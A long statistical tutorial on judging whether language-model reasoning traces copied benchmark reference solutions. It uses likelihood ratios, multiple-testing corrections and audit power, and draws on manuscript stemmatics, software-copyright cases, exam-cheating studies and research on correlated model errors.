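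This would be correct if the two marks were independent within each group of traces. In the control traces they clearly aren't. If they were, we would expect both marks in 2% × 0.2% of control traces, or one in 25,000, but they occur together in 3 of the 2,000. The investigator should use this joint count:

> 24% ÷ 0.15% = 160

The probability of access is then about 62%. The calculation also works one mark at a time. Among traces that already take the detour, 40% of those with access use zeta, compared with 7.5% of the controls. The use of zeta therefore multiplies the strength of the evidence by 5.3, from 30 to 160.

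Marks can occur together without copying if solvers learned them together, for example from a workbook that counts in half-boxes and calls totals zeta. Sullivan criticised the Los Angeles prosecutor for ignoring this kind of link, since many men with beards also have moustaches. In the British case of Sally Clark, who was accused of murdering her two babies, an expert squared the 1 in 8,500 chance of a cot death to get about 1 in 73 million. The expert ignored the possibility that two deaths in one family could have had a shared cause.

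DNA evidence has this problem too. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) discusses Y-chromosome profiles, which combine values measured at several sites. Because a father passes the Y chromosome to his son as a block, multiplying the frequencies of the individual values doesn't generally give the right frequency for the whole profile.

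The wrong total 86 and the wrong answer 67 are an extreme case of dependence. Suppose 86 appears in 10 of the 2,000 control traces and half of those with access, which gives a ratio of 100. If all these traces then subtract 19 correctly, every one ends in 67. Given the 86, the 67 is certain whether or not the model copied, so it has a ratio of 1. The two numbers together are therefore one mark with a ratio of 100, and treating them as separate marks would wrongly give 100 × 100 = 10,000. The 67 would be a separate mark only if it didn't follow from the trace's arithmetic, for example if the trace contained the correct total of 84 and then 84 − 19 = 67.

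A missing mark also changes the ratio. The detour has a ratio of 30 if nobody has checked what the trace calls the total. If the investigator checks and doesn't find the name zeta, the ratio falls to about 19, because 36% of traces with access and 1.85% of controls take the detour without using that name.

### What else could explain the match?

"Not copied" covers several possibilities, including independent work and a common source. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) gives the rule for such cases, which is to weight the probability of the evidence under each explanation by how plausible that explanation was beforehand, then add the weighted probabilities.

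Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model without access to the reference solution learned from the workbook, in which case it would show both marks 20% of the time. Suppose also that none of the control models had seen the workbook. The probability of the match without copying becomes

> 0.99 × 0.15% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.35%

Including a possibility that the investigator initially considered very unlikely lowers the ratio by more than half, from 160 to about 69, and the probability of access from 62% to 41%. Leaving that possibility out is the same as giving it a probability of zero.

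The counts are also uncertain. For three matches in 2,000 traces, the standard exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.44%. Even if the 24% is exactly right, the ratio could be anything from 55 to about 780, and the probability of access anything from 36% to 89%. The usual approximation, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, would put the lower limit below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. It fails here despite the 2,000 traces because only three of them contain both marks.

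Ignoring this kind of uncertainty can make a weak result look strong. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested for contamination using models' internal activations, subtracting an estimated correction for differences between the texts. When the correction was treated as exact, one result had a p-value of 0.0075, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 0.75% of the time without contamination. When Braun included the correction's uncertainty, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and Braun concluded that the test had detected nothing.

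### What if no control trace contains the mark?

None of the 2,000 control traces contains "remaning". Dividing by a rate of zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite and copying certain, but the true rate could easily be above zero. If it were 0.15%, a sample of 2,000 would still miss the typo about 5% of the time:

> (1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a feature never appears in n independent traces, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 ÷ n. The typo never appears in 2,000 independent traces, so the upper bound on its rate is about 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. Since 15% of the traces with access reproduce the typo, its ratio is at least about 15% ÷ 0.15% = 100.

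It is hard to tell how far above 100 the likelihood ratio might be, because a count of zero barely distinguishes one low rate from another. Kaur calculates that a safety test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no harmful answers if the true rate of harm is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. The same comparison gives 0.37 for 2,000 control traces without the typo. That is only modest evidence for the lower rate, yet the likelihood ratio would be twice as large at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

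Forensic statisticians face this problem when a crime-scene profile matches a suspect but is not in their database. Cereda and colleagues compare nine ways of handling it. The simplest adds the crime-scene profile to the n profiles in the database and estimates its frequency as 1 ÷ (n + 1), so the ratio is n + 1. A more cautious Bayesian method starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely and gives a ratio of (n + 3) ÷ 2.

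With 2,000 controls, these formulas give ratios of 2,001 and about 1,000. Both assume that a guilty suspect always matches, but a model with access reproduces the typo only 15% of the time, which reduces the ratios to about 300 and 150. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the probability of access is then 75% by the first formula and 60% by the second. If the ratio were at its lower bound of 100, the probability would be about 50%.

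In methods of this kind, the number of controls limits the strength of the evidence, however strange the mark looks. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) derives the same maximum of n + 1 for a single trait, and a ratio of 1 when the database is empty. Some of the other methods that Cereda and colleagues compare can exceed this limit because they use more of the database. One uses the number of profiles that occur exactly once. If 1,900 of 2,000 profiles did, it would give a ratio of about 40,000, since nearly every profile in such a population must be very rare. This method would hardly help with the typo, because most control traces contain no misspelling. If 20 of 2,000 control traces each contained a different misspelling, the same formula would give about 2,020.

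### Searching many traces, references and features

An investigator who searches enough traces will find matches even if no model copied anything. Suppose an investigator screens 5,000 traces, 50 of which had access, for the detour and the name together. About 12 of the 50 will show both marks, and so will about 7 of the other 4,950. Each flagged trace still has a 62% chance of having had access, because the prior odds of 1 to 99 already account for how rare access is. But if the investigator reported all 19 as copies, about 7 of those reports would be wrong.

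Searching many reference solutions for a match is similar to searching a police database for a suspect, which *Forensic identification* (2012) analyses. If everyone in the database was equally likely to be guilty and only one person matches, the likelihood ratio for "the culprit is in this database" is smaller than the ratio for a single named suspect by a factor equal to the size of the database. But the prior probability that the culprit is in the database is larger by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out. Someone who compares a trace with 100 references can therefore account for the search in either the likelihood ratio or the prior odds, but shouldn't do so in both.

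Searching many features is more dangerous, because it's easy to forget how many features could have matched. Suppose there are ten reference solutions with 20 oddities each, and that each oddity independently appears in 0.2% of control traces. The chance that an innocent trace contains at least one of them is

> 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

An investigator who tests 200 oddities, notices the one that matched, and then looks up how rare it is will report a likelihood ratio based on 0.2%. The relevant figure is the 33% chance that at least one of the 200 would match by coincidence. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of features tested. To keep the overall rate below 5%, each of the 200 oddities would have to appear in fewer than 0.025% of control traces. Even for an oddity that never appears in the controls, showing that it is this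 rare would take about 12,000 control traces.

Investigators should list and define the mistakes and oddities they will look for before reading the suspect traces. Otherwise they can choose features that happen to match, or narrow a definition to fit. With a fixed list, they can run the same search on every control trace and count how often they find a match at least as striking as the one in the suspect trace. This count accounts for both the number of features and the dependence between them.

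Contamination researchers take similar precautions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) choose their detection score on one set of texts and measure how well it works on a second. They fix the score before opening the third set, which they audit. Braun criticises an earlier detector whose developers searched a model's layers for the one that worked best and reported the result without correcting for the search.

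Correcting for multiple tests can make an apparently significant result inconclusive. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model five times on benchmark questions in different forms, and compared how strongly each form affected a measure of the model's familiarity with the questions. Exact copies had the most effect, followed by paraphrases, questions with their words shuffled, and answers alone. Each of the three differences between consecutive forms was positive in all five runs, which has a probability of 0.5⁵ = 0.031 if positive and negative differences are equally likely. Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, raised this to 0.094. Shihab and colleagues call the pattern consistent but not individually significant.

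The number of tests in an audit grows quickly. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on eight public datasets with two kinds of question, for a total of 112 tests. At their significance level of 0.01, about one false positive would be expected if no model had seen any of the data. They also included a synthetic dataset as a negative control to check directly for false positives.

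When an audit flags many items, avoiding every false alarm may be too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items. To keep that share to at most 5%, an investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests. The investigator then flags the item with that p-value and every item before it. *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this idea to select benchmark items suitable for testing several models at once.

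### Repeated samples on one problem

The 2,000 control traces might come from asking 20 models to solve the pen problem 100 times each. They would then contain much less information than 2,000 independent traces, because a model that likes half-boxes will probably use them again. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard measure of this loss, the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of samples from each model, and ρ is the correlation between those samples, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, and the 2,000 traces provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones. The upper bound on the typo's rate then rises from 0.15% to roughly 7.5%, and its likelihood ratio falls from at least 100 to at least 2.

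*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations this high when language models rated the same item ten times. They ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited number with correlation ρ is worth at most 1 ÷ ρ independent ratings, which is 2 when ρ is 0.5.

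Repeated samples from the suspect model need the same care. If the model writes zeta in eight of ten attempts, the investigator can't multiply eight ratios of 150 together, because one habit could explain all eight. Shihab and colleagues treat everything a model produces for one benchmark item as a single outcome.

What an investigator should sample depends on the question. To estimate how often a particular model writes zeta without access to the reference solution, an investigator should sample that model repeatedly. A claim about comparable solvers in general requires sampling many models, and a claim about a whole benchmark requires sampling many problems.

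### How many problems does an audit need?

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence from a match once an auditor has found it. The auditor also needs to know the audit's power, which is the probability of finding a match if the model saw part of the benchmark.

Shihab and colleagues show that three things determine it: the share α of the benchmark's items that the model saw, the number m of items in the audit, and how differently the model behaves on items it has seen. For a given detection score, they measure that difference by e, the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items divided by the standard deviation among unseen ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting contamination and a 5% chance of a false alarm, an audit needs roughly

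> m ≈ (2.486 ÷ (α × e))²

If e is 1 and the model saw 10% of the items, the audit needs 618 items. If the model saw only 5%, the audit needs four times as many. If the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items, no audit is large enough.

But the formula can be badly wrong for rare marks. Suppose every problem in a benchmark had one mark as informative as zeta, which appears in 0.2% of traces without access and 30% of traces with it. Then e is about 6.7, and with 10% of problems seen, the formula gives a sample size of only 14 problems. An audit of that size would have a 36% chance of containing at least one mark, so it couldn't have 80% power. If the auditor requires at least two marks before raising the alarm, the audit needs about 94 problems to reach 80% power, with a false-alarm rate of about 1.6%. The formula fails because it treats the average score as following a bell curve,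 which is a poor approximation when the score depends on a few rare yes-or-no events.

Shihab and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments. They trained small models further on half of a text collection and then tried to detect that half. The sample sizes from the formula should have given 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74% in all nine combinations of model and text that passed their validity checks. Simulating the planned test on existing controls worked better, giving sample sizes with 79% to 92% power in eight of the combinations but no sample size in the ninth.

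A small audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen a benchmark. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three contamination detectors on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 results were correct. One detector generates its own control text with a small language model. When that model was trained on only 2,000 texts per collection, about the size of a benchmark, its text was easy to tell from real text, and the detector was right in 12 of 32 cases. When it was trained on nearly the full collections, the detector was right in 23.

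Another detector made errors that a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. It compares a model's familiarity with suspect texts to its familiarity with control texts it hasn't seen. It wrongly flagged the OLMo 2 models as having trained on questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that these false results came from differences in difficulty, style or construction between the suspect and control questions.

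## Which kinds of mark say the most?

The likelihood ratio compares how often copiers reproduce a mark with how often independent solvers produce it. Both rates can differ greatly between a misspelling and an unusual order of steps. Scholars who edit old manuscripts have long had to decide which shared features show that two texts are related, and most of the rule they use also works for reasoning traces.

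### How editors use the errors of scribes

Most ancient works survive only as copies of copies. Editors work out how the manuscripts are related by looking for shared errors, an approach called Lachmann's method after the nineteenth-century German scholar Karl Lachmann. Shared correct readings don't help, because two scribes will agree if both preserve the original wording.

Many shared errors don't help show copying. The classicist Paul Maas called the useful ones *Leitfehler*, or indicative errors. According to the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, these are errors that several copyists could not easily have made independently and that a later copyist could not easily have corrected.

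In *Stemmatologisches*, Ziffer (2021) published a one-page text from October 1935 in which Maas first defined two types of useful error. A conjunctive error shows that manuscripts belong together. In an example from the University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive*, one manuscript has the Latin word that the context requires, *omnia* ("all"), while two others have *divina* ("divine"). Two scribes are unlikely to have made this change separately. A separative error shows that one manuscript does not descend from another. The University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* reproduces Maas's definition, which requires an error that no scribe of the period could have removed by conjecture. If a later manuscript has the correct text there, its scribe must have had a different source.

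Language models can correct many more errors than scribes could, so separative errors are rare in reasoning traces. If a reference solution gets 14 × 6 wrong, a trace that gives 84 might still have copied everything else, because almost any model can do that multiplication.

But a mark that copiers usually correct can still be strong evidence when they leave it in. The typo "remaning" had a likelihood ratio of at least 100 in the invented counts, although only 15% of traces with access kept it. If copiers kept a mark 15% of the time instead of 60%, its ratio would fall only by a factor of four, while marks can easily differ in rarity by a factor of a thousand.

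Lachmann's method fails when a scribe used several sources, such as by copying one manuscript and correcting it against another. The result may share one error with manuscript A and a different error with manuscript C, so no single family tree fits. Editors call this contamination, which is unrelated to benchmark contamination. Maas thought there was no remedy for it, and many later editors have traced relationships passage by passage instead.

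A model can mix sources too, because its training data may contain many solutions to the same problem. A trace might contain the half-boxes from one website and the name zeta from another. An investigator who expects a single source could wrongly attribute both marks to the reference solution, or dismiss each website because it has only one of them. It is safer to record where each mark occurs in the trace and which candidate sources contain it.

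### Typos

Nothing else in a solution depends on a typo, so a model may reproduce it when copying word for word but will probably correct it when rewording the sentence. Human copiers make similar changes. *Applying Text Analysis for Detecting Academic Misconduct on a Statistics Exam* (Whitaker, 2025) describes students who photographed their answers and sent them to others. The recipients retyped the answers, often changing the spelling, punctuation and capital letters but keeping the sentences similar.

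A corrected typo is weak evidence against copying. The High Court of Justice's *PQ Systems Europe Ltd & Anor. v Jeff Aughton & Anor* (2023) concerns Aughton, an English programmer who left his employer and wrote competing software. His new program contained a list of chart types that closely matched a list in a program he had written in his old job. The old list misspelled "individuals" as "invividuals", and the new one spelled it correctly. Aughton argued that the difference showed he hadn't copied the list. The judge replied that someone who pasted the list and read it through would have corrected the typo, and he found that Aughton had copied it.

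Some typos are common enough to occur independently. Many people write "seperate", so that misspelling is weaker evidence of copying than "remaning". A typo that is already in the problem statement is not evidence of copying from the reference solution. If the question had contained "the remaning pens", every solver would have seen the misspelling. Before counting a typo, an auditor should search for it in the question and any material supplied with it, and should record the exact spelling and where it occurs.

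Typos barely affect measures of overall similarity. Whitaker used the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, and divided it by the length of the longer text. The reference solution to the pen problem has about 260 characters, so a trace that repeats the typo differs in similarity by less than half a percentage point from one that corrects it.

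### Wrong numbers and false claims

A false claim is one of the most useful marks because it is still false after rewording. *Who's Cheating?* describes an at-home politics exam that about 170 German students took. Two students gave very similar answers that mentioned "semipresident systems", a term that does not exist in the literature and that no other student used. Both also wrongly said that a directly elected president is responsible to parliament. A careful student could have removed the odd term by paraphrasing, but would have had to know that the claim was false to remove it.

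The innocent explanation for a shared mistake is a common misconception. An auditor can check for this by stating the claim in neutral words and counting how many control traces make it in any form. If many do, the claim isn't a mark of copying.

A wrong number also stays in the trace when the model rewords the solution, unless the model recalculates it. The auditor should record which calculation produced the number. A stronger model is more likely to correct the number while copying, but it is also less likely to make the mistake independently. The likelihood ratio could therefore be higher or lower than for a weak model.

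The steps after the wrong number also matter. Suppose the reference solution gave 14 × 6 as 86 but ended with the correct answer, 65, perhaps because an editor fixed the answer and overlooked the total. A trace that goes from 86 to 65 repeats the break in the reasoning as well as the wrong number. In the invented counts, every control trace with 86 went on to 67, so this break is rarer than an error carried through to the end, and is therefore stronger evidence of copying.

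This applies only if the reference solution contains the same break. If the reference had the correct total of 84, a trace that went from 86 to 65 would share only the right answer with it. The model might have seen that answer somewhere, or it might have written 86 by mistake while working with the right total.

### Names, wording and comments

Here is the half-box solution as a short program, without the arithmetic error:

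```
def pens_left():
    # same trick as for the pencils
    halves = 7 * 2
    zeta = halves * 6
    return zeta - 19
```

The name `zeta` is a mark, but `pens_left` is a much weaker one, since the question asks how many pens are left. "Let x be the number of pens" isn't a mark, because math textbooks constantly use the phrase and x is the usual name for an unknown. The auditor should also record what each name stands for. If the reference solution uses `zeta` for the total, a trace that uses it for the number of boxes has only part of the mark.

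Names often survive light rewording, because changing one means changing it everywhere. In a program, though, a single search-and-replace is enough.

An unusual word raises the same problem of deciding who would use it. An instructor Whitaker knew noticed that 4 of 32 students had written "showcase", as in "the graph showcase a normal distribution". Whitaker doubted how much this proved, because the students might have learned English in the same way or had the same mathematics teacher. He compared all the answers in the class and found a fifth student whose answers were unusually similar to those of the four. The first of the five to finish the exam later admitted to sharing photographs of it. The odd word helped find the group, but searching for that word alone would have missed the fifth student.

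A long stretch of identical wording can be weaker evidence of copying than one odd word. In the politics exam, several students gave exactly the same answer to one question, but that answer was short and full of technical terms. Their other answers had little in common, and the teachers concluded that systematic collusion was very unlikely.

Comments in code are notes for human readers, and the computer ignores them. A model that copies a program may copy its comments too, although it can easily delete or reword them. Many comments, such as "add the numbers", are also too ordinary to be marks. The comment about pencils is different because the pen problem doesn't mention pencils. The author was presumably thinking of an earlier exercise, and a solver who had never seen that exercise would have no reason to mention pencils. An auditor should check whether each unusual comment makes sense given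 only the task. An automated auditor of coding benchmarks, which a later section describes, weighs comments alongside verbatim code.

### Order, detours and omissions

The order of two steps can be a mark only if a solver could exchange them. In the pen problem, a solver has to find the total before subtracting from it, so everyone does these steps in the same order. A short proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n leaves more freedom:

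> If n is odd, write n = 2k + 1. Then n² + n = 2(2k + 1)(k + 1), which is even. If n is even, write n = 2k. Then n² + n = 2k(2k + 1), which is also even.

The two cases are independent, so the proof could have started with even n. Suppose that 20% of control traces start with odd n, as this proof does. A trace that does the same then has a likelihood ratio of at most 5, even if copiers always keep the order. A shared order in a longer list can be much stronger evidence, because five exchangeable steps have 120 possible orders. But those orders aren't equally likely, since most solvers will follow the order of the question or put names in alphabetical order. The auditor should note which steps depend on each other and compare only the order of the rest.

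Order usually survives rewording, and copiers may not realise that it needs changing. Aughton agreed that the order of the chart types in his program was arbitrary. Their reference numbers were also arbitrary, jumping from 1 for "Histogram" to 5 for "Pareto". The old program had the same order and the same gaps. Aughton suggested that he might have taken both lists from a book or the internet, but the High Court of Justice considered this unrealistic. A shared source would have needed to contain the arbitrary details too, and although a book could well list the chart types, it would be unlikely to number them with the same gaps.

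Some copiers change the order on purpose. *Who's Cheating?* describes two students who gave the same two arguments in a different order. The exam software had saved their drafts, which showed that the second student had typed the arguments in the first student's order but inserted the later one above the earlier one. A reasoning trace may not have drafts, in which case an auditor who finds the reference solution's steps in a different order can't tell whether the model rearranged them.

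To test whether a detour is needless, the auditor can remove it and see if the rest of the solution still works. A paraphrase will usually keep the detour but may rename it, so the auditor should look for the quantities the detour produces. A direct solution does not need the number 14, so a trace that counts "14 packs of six" takes the same detour without using the word "half-box".

The usual innocent explanation for a detour is that somebody taught it, as the old workbook might have taught half-boxes. That explanation is less plausible for a leftover step that serves no purpose, because nobody would teach it.

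Omissions are the least reliable of these marks. Suppose a reference solution tries to prove that n² + n is even but covers only odd n, and a trace does the same. The model may have copied the gap, or it may have missed even n independently. Scribes often made the same omission independently when a phrase occurred twice on a page, because their eyes could jump from the first occurrence to the second. Different solvers can also leave out the same step because it seems obvious.

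A missing step is more suspicious if the rest of the text still depends on it. If the reference proof and the trace both treat only one case but end with "so both cases give an even number", someone may have deleted a paragraph from the reference proof and the model may have copied what remained. Rewording won't restore the missing case, although a capable model might notice the gap and fill it. Text-matching software can't easily find omissions, so the auditor needs a list of what control traces normally include.

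### How courts have treated shared errors

Copyright courts have reached similar conclusions. In a 1990 English case that the *PQ Systems* judgment quotes, the judge gave the greatest weight to "the small, redundant, even mistaken elements" that two works share, because these are the least likely to result from independent design. Publishers of maps and directories have added such errors on purpose, as a later section explains.

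*EF Johnson Co. v. Uniden Corp. of America*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in 1985, covers nearly every kind of mark. E.F. Johnson made two-way radios for vehicles such as taxis and police cars, with software that let many users share a few radio channels. In April 1985, Uniden introduced a cheaper radio that worked with Johnson's system. Johnson's engineers extracted the program from one of these radios, compared it with their own and concluded that Uniden had copied it. Access was easy to establish because Uniden's engineers admitted taking Johnson's program off its chips, converting it into readable form and drawing flow charts of it.

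Uniden had to use the same seven-digit pattern as Johnson, 1011000, because the radios recognised each other's transmissions by it, and the judge accepted this. Uniden also needed a table of ones and zeros, called an H-matrix, to detect errors in the signal. But the table could have had any of 32 layouts, and Uniden's was identical to Johnson's. If an independent engineer were equally likely to choose any layout, this match would have a likelihood ratio of at most 32.

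Uniden also challenged the copyright by arguing that such tables had long been in general scientific use. The judge found that a Johnson engineer had created this one with a program that generated pseudorandom sequences. That makes it very unlikely that both companies took the table from a textbook.

Other matches made sense only on Johnson's hardware. Johnson's program examined 56 bits of the signal at a time because its Intel processor couldn't handle more. Uniden used a faster Hitachi processor, and a larger sample would have detected errors better, but Uniden's program also examined 56 bits. Johnson had loaded the H-matrix in reverse order because the Intel processor counted down more efficiently than up. The Hitachi processor counted equally efficiently in both directions, yet Uniden's table was in reverse order too.

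Uniden's program even contained the results of mistakes at Johnson. Two Johnson engineers had miscommunicated, so their program included a second table that was almost entirely unnecessary. Uniden's program had an identical table. Johnson had also abandoned a feature that would have let users talk and listen at the same time, but an engineer had accidentally left three of its instructions in the code. The same three instructions were in the same place in Uniden's program. A Uniden engineer testified that they were there on purpose, in case the company added such a feature later, but the judge didn't believe him.

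Finally, both programs had the same bug. The software was supposed to give users a busy signal when the dispatcher they wanted was talking to somebody else. Instead, one busy dispatcher blocked calls to every dispatcher on the same base station. The judge thought it plausible that both companies had made this mistake independently, but found it more likely that Uniden had copied it. He described the bug and the superfluous instructions as perhaps the most telling similarities.

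Uniden's main exhibit against copying was a line-by-line comparison in which the programs looked quite different. The judge was unconvinced because different processors need different commands, so even a faithful translation would not match line by line. The bug and the leftover instructions remained even though the translation had changed most of the wording.

The decision has limits as a guide to evidence. It granted a preliminary injunction, which meant only that Johnson would probably win. The judge had no count of how often independent engineers make the same mistakes. Two other companies sold radios that worked with Johnson's system, and their software could have served as a control if they had written it independently. Because Uniden had admitted studying the program, the judge didn't have to infer access from the errors alone, as someone investigating a memorised solution often must.

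### Why program-similarity tools discard names

Teachers who suspect that students have copied each other's programs often use MOSS, a tool from Stanford University, or JPlag, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Both are designed to ignore changes that take a student a few minutes, such as renaming variables, deleting comments or changing the layout.

MOSS removes these features, cuts the remaining text into short overlapping pieces and looks for pieces that two programs share. JPlag turns each program into a list of tokens, each standing for a type of instruction such as "assign a value" or "return a result". It then searches for long runs of tokens that occur in both lists, and calculates

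> similarity = 2 × matched tokens ÷ (tokens in program A + tokens in program B)

Here are two more programs for the pen problem:

```
def count():                 def remaining():
    a = 7 * 2                    total = 7 * 12
    b = a * 6                    left = total - 19
    return b - 19                return left
```

The program on the left is the half-box program with new names and without its comment. JPlag would reduce both versions to the same tokens (start a function, assign, assign, return, end the function), so a student could not hide the copying by renaming the variables. But the program on the right, which doesn't use half-boxes, also has the same tokens. JPlag ignores matches this short because they often occur by chance. A long run of matching tokens in a program with hundreds of instructions is much harder to explain by chance.

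This design makes the tools discard `zeta`, the comment about pencils and every typo in a name. They also give little weight to short oddities. If Johnson's and Uniden's programs had each contained 500 tokens, three matching leftover instructions would have added at most 0.6 percentage points to their similarity. On their own, those instructions would have been too short for JPlag to count. *Who's Cheating?* gives a similar warning about ordinary text. Spell-checking answers before comparing them can make the comparison more accurate, but may delete shared typos, which the paper calls "smoking guns".

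Both tools make some allowance for innocent matches. Both let teachers exclude code they gave to the whole class, and MOSS can also ignore passages that occur in many of the submitted programs. These options correspond to the two conditions for a mark, since they remove features that came with the task and features that many solvers share.

An auditor can use such a tool to find traces whose structure resembles the reference solution, then compare the original texts for names, comments and typos. However, the first step may miss a trace that shares only one or two strange details with the reference solution.

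### A ranking of the marks

The table starts with the marks that are usually the strongest evidence of copying when they appear in a trace. A mark near the top may still be hard to find, because copiers may remove it. Each row applies only if the mark isn't in the question and the task doesn't require it.

| Kind of mark | Rarity without copying | Persistence after rewording | Ease of innocent explanation |
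|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value followed by an answer that doesn't fit it | Very high | Medium; a model may recalculate | Hard; an unwritten correction |
| Leftover step or comment with no purpose in this task | Very high | Medium for steps, low for comments | Hard; a common source with the same leftover |
| Specific false claim | High | High, unless the model knows better | Medium; a shared misconception |
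| Unusual typo | High | Low | Medium; the same slip or a common source |
| Wrong number carried through | Medium to high | Medium; a model may recalculate | Medium; a common slip |
| Arbitrary order of many steps | Medium to high | High | Medium; a convention or a common source |
| Odd name | Medium to high | Low in code, medium in prose | Medium; a habit or a common source |
| Needless detour | Medium | High | Easy; a taught method |
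| Omission | Low | Medium to high | Easy; brevity or forgetfulness |

The order of the rows and the ratings are judgments based on the reasoning and cases above. Courts and exam investigators give examples of most of these marks but not how often copiers and independent solvers produce them. Lee and colleagues' figures for code come closer to a measurement and give a likelihood ratio of 10, but they cover verbatim fragments of any kind. Manuscript editors have tried to assign numerical weights to types of variant, but the University of Helsinki still describes the evaluation as largely a task for philologists.

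The positions of typos and detours are especially uncertain, because they depend on the model and the problem.

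## How often do models share mistakes without copying?

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, even if different companies built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

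For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same option on questions they both got wrong. They ignored right answers because accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. On HELM, the average pair agreed on 60% of the questions they both missed, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Nearly every pair agreed more often than random choice would predict.

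Random choice underestimates how often independent errors match, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the exam example where some wrong options are more popular, two students working alone would choose the same wrong option on 46% of the questions they both missed. But some tests show even more agreement than HELM. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

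When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. The regression for HELM predicts that two models of average accuracy from different developers would agree on 60% of the questions both got wrong, and on 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that also uses the probability a model gives to each option.

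One explanation is that models become more alike as they improve. Another is that accurate models rarely miss easy questions, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although accurate models may choose nearly right ones more often. Under either explanation, a shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the suspected model is strong.

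Older models shared mistakes too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. Each of these questions had nine wrong options, and if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most common one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, so on some questions nearly every model chose the same wrong option.

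On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Less extreme agreement is usually not due to a flawed key. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles with free-text answers, checked 532 wrong answers that had each occurred at least six times and found that only three should have been marked correct.

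### A pair that agreed almost every time

On HELM, text-unicorn from Google and palmyra-x-v3 from the company Writer stand out among pairs of models. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of those (99.87%). Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two.

The two names most likely refer to the same model, or to two slightly different versions of it. The models answered separately, and they can't have copied these answers from the benchmark's key, because the answers are all wrong according to the key. If two students had handed them in, an examiner would conclude that one had copied from the other. For comparison, two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, and one of them is apparently a close relative of the other with vision added.

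A high rate of shared errors over thousands of questions is therefore evidence about how two models are related, but it doesn't show where either model got a particular answer. The relationship also affects how an investigator should count control traces. If text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 both called the total zeta in the pen problem, the two traces would probably reflect one model's habit, so they shouldn't count as two independent observations.

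### Allowing for tempting wrong answers

To tell whether two models are unusually similar, we need to know how often other models make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built this into their measure. They had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For models i and j, they calculated the rate of correlated wrong answers (CWA):

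> CWA = Σ cᵢ(a) × cⱼ(a) ÷ Σ [nᵢ × nⱼ − cᵢ(y) × cⱼ(y)]

Here cᵢ(a) is the number of times model i gave answer a, nᵢ is its number of usable answers, and y is the correct answer. The top sum covers every wrong answer to every question, and the bottom sum covers every question. CWA is the share of pairings in which both models gave the same wrong answer, out of all pairings in which at least one model was wrong.

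Suppose model A answers the pen problem with 67 three times and with the correct 65 twice, while model B answers 67 twice and 65 three times. Their answers can be paired in 25 ways. Both are right in 2 × 3 = 6 of these, which leaves 19, and both say 67 in 3 × 2 = 6. CWA is then 6 ÷ 19, or about 0.32. (Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100%, because it uses only pairings in which both models are wrong.)

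The baseline comes from the other 36 models. If pᵢ and pⱼ are the two models' error rates, and h is the average probability that two wrong answers to the same question from the other models match, then

> expected CWA = h × pᵢpⱼ ÷ (pᵢ + pⱼ − pᵢpⱼ)
>
> κ = (CWA − expected CWA) ÷ (1 − expected CWA)

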